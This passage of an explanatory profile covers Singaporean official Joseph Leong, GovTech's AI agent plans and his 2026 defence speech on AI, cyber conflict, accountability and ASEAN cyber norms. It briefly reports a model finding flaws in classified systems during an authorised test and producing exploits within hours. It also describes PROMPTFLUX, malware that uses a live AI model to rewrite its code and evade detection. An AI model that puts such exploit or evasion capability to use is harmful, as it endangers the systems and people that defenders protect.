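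The messages are better evidence of his public priorities. In 2023 he signed a message supporting rapid adoption of AI, and in the next two reports he signed messages supporting safety testing and public trust. The messages do not show that he chose the tools or pressed for the safety work, which engineers and managers under the chief executive carried out.

### AI agents and restructuring in 2026

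GovTech's newer plans involve AI agents, and some of the preparation was done while Leong was chairman. In 2024/25 GovTech included agents in a 12-week AI course for more than 1,000 officers. *S'pore to test AI agents for delivery of public services* (Boo, 2025) reports that by August 2025 the government was experimenting with agents that might help citizens apply for business licences or help social workers with paperwork.

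The larger plans became public after he moved to the defence ministry. In June 2026 The Star reported that GovTech was developing a registry of the AI agents that public officers use, to track who owns each agent and what it does. The registry is part of AI Assistant Desk, a set of tools intended to give every officer a secure digital assistant. GovTech was testing it with some officers and planned a wider release later that year, according to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*.

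A registry can show who is responsible when an agent sends the wrong letter or changes the wrong record, and what else the agent did. It cannot prevent such errors, so GovTech would depend on the other parts of the plan to do that, which Goh described as customisable rules and a set of approved AI tools. In October 2026, the government was still running trials on the responsible use of agents and was revising its frameworks to account for them, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

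In July 2026 GovTech made 93 people redundant in the first phase of a two-year restructuring. Its chairman called this "not an AI-driven downsizing exercise" (Low, 2026, *GovTech retrenches 93 staff in first phase of agency's 2-year workforce transformation*). MDDI (2026) told Parliament that GovTech was moving from one-off projects to products that its own teams would build, run and improve. It said GovTech would therefore need more engineers and designers and fewer people to manage projects and vendors, and that its total workforce would grow.

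That explanation is credible, because the change of direction began before 2026. In his 2023/24 message, Leong had already made "building excellent products" one of GovTech's main priorities, and MDDI said the agency had been changing its mix of staff for several years, but too slowly. The redundancies came under Chng but followed partly from a strategy Leong had endorsed.

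## Permanent Secretary for defence since April 2026, and his speech on AI

Leong returned to the defence ministry on the day he gave up his digital posts. He succeeded Chan Heng Kee, who had been Permanent Secretary (Defence) since December 2019 and left to become head of the civil service, according to the Public Service Division. Within four months, Leong gave a speech on AI and conflict that went well beyond the short passages on AI in his GovTech messages.

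### Defence and Defence Development

The ministry's two permanent secretaries seem to divide its work roughly into policy and capability. Leong held the Defence Development post from 2019 to 2022. The post covers research, capability development and acquisitions, according to *Ng Chee Khern*, the Civil Service College's profile of an earlier holder.

His present responsibilities are less clear, because MINDEF's *Organisation* lists the ministry's departments but not which permanent secretary oversees each one. His public engagements suggest a focus on policy and foreign relations. In August 2026 he called on Malaysia's defence minister and co-chaired the top policy meeting of the Five Power Defence Arrangements, which link Singapore and Malaysia with Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (MINDEF, *Permanent Secretary (Defence) Mr Joseph Leong Visits Malaysia*, 2026).

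Decisions about buying military AI therefore probably fall more to Leong's colleague Ng Chad-Son. Ng replaced Melvyn Ong on 1 September 2026, according to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirement and Appointments* (2026). He previously ran the Defence Science and Technology Agency, which develops and supplies the military's technology, and now also oversees national research and development.

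### The Digital Defence Symposium

Leong spoke on 20 July 2026 at the welcome dinner for the fourth Digital Defence Symposium, a conference on cyber and information threats that began in 2023. The hosts were RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, and ACICE, the Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence of the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

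The ministers set up ACICE in June 2021 to help their countries cooperate against cyberattacks and disinformation. It runs a Telegram channel and a malware-sharing platform through which ASEAN militaries exchange unclassified information on threats, according to RSIS's *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace* (2026).

More than 300 officials, academics and company experts from 35 countries attended the symposium, according to MINDEF's *Defence Officials and Experts Discuss Building Digital and Information Resilience* (2026). The ministry counts China and the United States among the event's partner nations. The dinner guests included General Sir Rob Magowan, who commands Britain's military cyber forces, and Yun Byung-se, who had chaired an international commission on military AI.

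CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026) attributed Leong's remark to the country in its headline. Staff may have written part of the speech, as they may have with the GovTech messages, and a permanent secretary addressing foreign officers speaks for the ministry. But Leong delivered the speech himself and MINDEF published it under his name, so it is better evidence of his public position than the AI agreements his former ministers signed.

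### Leong's argument

In *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong* (2026), Leong began by saying that AI was turning from a tool into "an actor in its own right". He was referring mainly to agentic AI, and stressed the speed and scale at which it can act. Defenders already use AI agents to hunt for malware and search millions of log entries, but AI also reduces the skill and time an attacker needs. Leong said that one person with access to the most advanced models could now do in minutes work that once took teams months.

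He then described growing rivalry between states, much of it short of open war, through attacks on digital systems and infrastructure and falsehoods meant to mislead voters and divide communities. Leong said information warfare could have a greater cumulative effect on a population than conventional force. He gave no evidence for this comparison, and the difference seems hard to measure.

Leong asked whether armed forces could adapt fast enough to these changes. He said defence organisations would have to redesign their policies, processes and institutions, and keep changing them, because buying new tools would not be enough.

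He then asked who is accountable as armed forces automate more of their work. "Machines cannot carry responsibility — people and institutions must," he said. He told the senior officials and commanders present that they could not delegate the problem to IT teams. Calling AI an actor is consistent with denying it responsibility, because a system can cause harm through its own choices without being something a court could punish.

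Finally, Leong called for dialogue, shared rules and confidence-building to help states avoid the worst outcomes. Each state has reasons to build the strongest cyber capabilities it can, but unrestrained competition could lead to escalation that harms them all. Confidence-building means steps that make a dangerous misunderstanding less likely, such as regular contact between militaries.

### The Mythos and PROMPTFLUX examples

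In one of two examples of how AI was changing cyber conflict, Leong said that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had "reportedly" identified vulnerabilities in classified systems within hours.

That is close to what an unnamed US official told the Associated Press. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together, and the official cautioned that it had not necessarily been able to exploit the flaws as quickly as it found them, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, had made a stronger claim at a congressional hearing that Mythos could "break into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in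 Classified US Systems*.

Leong chose the more cautious version. He did not mention that this was an authorised exercise and not an outside breach, a point made in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). Because the exercise was authorised, the US government learned of weaknesses it could then fix, so the example is as much about defence as attack. This fits Leong's warning that defenders without such models would be badly exposed.

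Another test is better evidence for his claim about speed. Anthropic's researchers measured how quickly Mythos could turn public fixes for recently disclosed software flaws into working attacks. It produced its first demonstration within 31 minutes, and the slowest of eight exploits for one product took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). So Leong was right that the time has shrunk, and organisations that are slow to install updates are most at risk. Specialists ran the test, so it does not show that an untrained person could do the same.

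His other example was PROMPTFLUX, which Leong described as malware that used a live AI model to rewrite parts of its own code and evade detection. He did not say who had found it, whether it had harmed anyone or how well it evaded detection, so his account does not show how large the threat is.

### Accountability when machines act quickly

Leong named the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain as one of the forums needed to work out accountability. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission in 2023. Yun chaired it, and its 17 other members included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and specialists in law, ethics and military strategy.

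Singapore's defence ministry commented on the commission's report before publication. One of the commissioners, Pak Shun Ng, is almost certainly the ministry's Brigadier-General Ng Pak Shun, who led an ACICE delegation to Manila (Daily Tribune, 2026).

The commission's main recommendation in *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025) was that AI systems comply with law and ethics from the earliest stage of development and throughout their use. It called this "responsibility by design" and applied it to the militaries that use AI as well as to the software. It also called for informed decisions about designing, testing and deploying each system for its particular setting. In the foreword, Yun also proposes red lines on AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. The report has separate guidance for states, militaries and industry.

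An international summit on military AI in 2026 took note of the recommendations, which is not a promise to follow them. The text published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs singles out responsibility by design, oversight and governance based on risk, under which more dangerous uses would normally face stricter controls.

The commission's approach helps with a problem in Leong's approach. Suppose an AI agent guarding a military network mistakenly flags a server as controlled by an attacker and disconnects it, and a hospital depends on that server. If the agent acts in a fraction of a second, no commander can stop it. Holding the commander responsible afterwards would not undo the harm, and might punish someone who had no real control. People can control the agent only through earlier choices, such as what it may disconnect, how thoroughly they test it and who can switch it off.

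Leong seems to have recognised this, because he asked how to "design for accountability" and not only whom to blame. There is also a good case for holding humans responsible even when machines act alone. A commander who expects to answer for an agent's mistakes has more reason to demand tests and limits before using it than one who can blame the software or the technicians.

But Leong did not say how to divide responsibility among the "people and institutions" involved. A company may train the model, a defence agency may adapt it, an officer may set its limits and a commander may order its use. The commission acknowledged that AI can make it uncertain how existing principles of responsibility apply, so the wider field has this gap too.

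He mentioned that military agents might carry out lethal tasks, but did not say whether a person must approve each use of lethal force or which tasks Singapore's forces would never give to a machine. This is unsurprising, since ministers normally announce such policies and few armed forces would reveal their operating limits to an audience from 35 countries.

A more serious omission is that Leong did not say which of his recommendations should take priority when they conflict. He wanted defence organisations to adapt quickly and also to master the risks. Careful testing takes time, and a military that thinks its rivals are moving faster will be tempted to cut it short. The commission warned that rapid innovation often comes "at the cost of safe and responsible practices".

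### The eleven UN cyber norms

The rules Leong wanted armed forces to apply already exist. A United Nations group of government experts drew up eleven voluntary, not legally binding norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. RSIS's commentary describes the first as cooperation between states on security, the third as preventing the misuse of a state's territory for cyberattacks, and the seventh as protecting critical infrastructure. Other norms are restraints, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure.

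ASEAN subscribed to the norms in principle in 2018, the first regional organisation to do so. In late 2024 it finished a checklist of practical steps for applying them, which its digital ministers endorsed. Leong was running Singapore's digital ministry at the time. In the speech he credited the digital ministers with this progress and said the defence sector now had to implement the norms too.

An obvious objection is that a state can ignore a voluntary norm with few consequences. In *After the Checklist*, Priyandita (2026) called the checklist a genuine achievement but argued that ASEAN has no shared way to decide when a state has broken a norm, or to respond. Priyandita wants willing members to pool their technical evidence and practise identifying attackers, starting with criminals and proxy groups because accusing a government is politically harder.

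A sophisticated hacking group known as UNC3886 recently got into Singapore's telecommunications networks, and civilian agencies and the armed forces responded with the country's largest joint cybersecurity operation, according to RSIS. If a state was behind the group, the norms did not deter it. Singapore has become more willing to attribute attacks publicly, but as Priyandita observed, it avoids naming the states involved.

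Leong's speech contained no plan for responding to violations. His approach still has merit, because governments can hardly agree that someone has broken a rule before they agree on what it requires. The norms could also give soldiers and civilian cyber defenders a common vocabulary, which RSIS found they often lack. Cooperation also appeals to small states because strong cyber defences are expensive and even the best can fail, as RSIS's *Strengthening Multilateralism in Cyber and Information Domains* argues.

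Quick progress on new rules at the UN was unlikely. A working group there ended in July 2025 having produced little that was new, according to WiredGov's *UN Norms* (2026), and a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, has replaced it. Leong welcomed that forum, but his own proposals were regional and more modest. They could reduce accidents and help neighbours work together, but they would do much less against a government that has decided an attack is worth the risk. Singapore still depends on its own defences against such an attack.

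### Commitments for 2027

Singapore chairs the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting in 2027, and Leong used the speech to set out what it would do on cyber security:

- **Norms:** Singapore will seek agreement among ASEAN's defence establishments to implement the eleven norms together, and will work with them on a set of guidelines. ACICE and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held a preparatory workshop in April 2026 and planned another for August.
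- **Exercise:** Singapore will host the first ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise alongside the next symposium. MINDEF describes it as hands-on technical training in cyber defence for military teams. ACICE will organise it with the Digital and Intelligence Service, the branch of Singapore's armed forces responsible for cyber operations and intelligence.
- **ACICE:** Singapore will strengthen the centre and its links with similar bodies, including Malaysia's ASEAN Cyber Defence Network. ACICE has already run a first training course with the United States.

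The exercise is the easiest commitment to check, because it either takes place or does not. The guidelines could be issued as promised and still change very little. Priyandita fears that the existing checklist will become an annual formality, and military guidelines could too unless governments pay for the training and staff to apply them.

Defence Minister Chan Chun Sing formally took over the chairmanship in the Philippines in late October 2026. AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026) reports Chan's support for practical cooperation but does not mention the norms or the exercise. Cyber security will also have to compete with other work for attention. *Singapore to steer 'mutually beneficial' US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that Singapore has agreed to help develop the framework in 2027,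 while member states differ over how close to move to Washington.

The Digital and Intelligence Service opened a training command on 6 November, according to MINDEF's *Latest Releases*. This is the kind of institutional change Leong had called for, though the announcement does not connect it to him. He appears to have made no further public remarks on AI by early December 2026. The ministry's account of his August visit to Malaysia covers regional security and military exercises, and the speeches it published in early November were by Chan.
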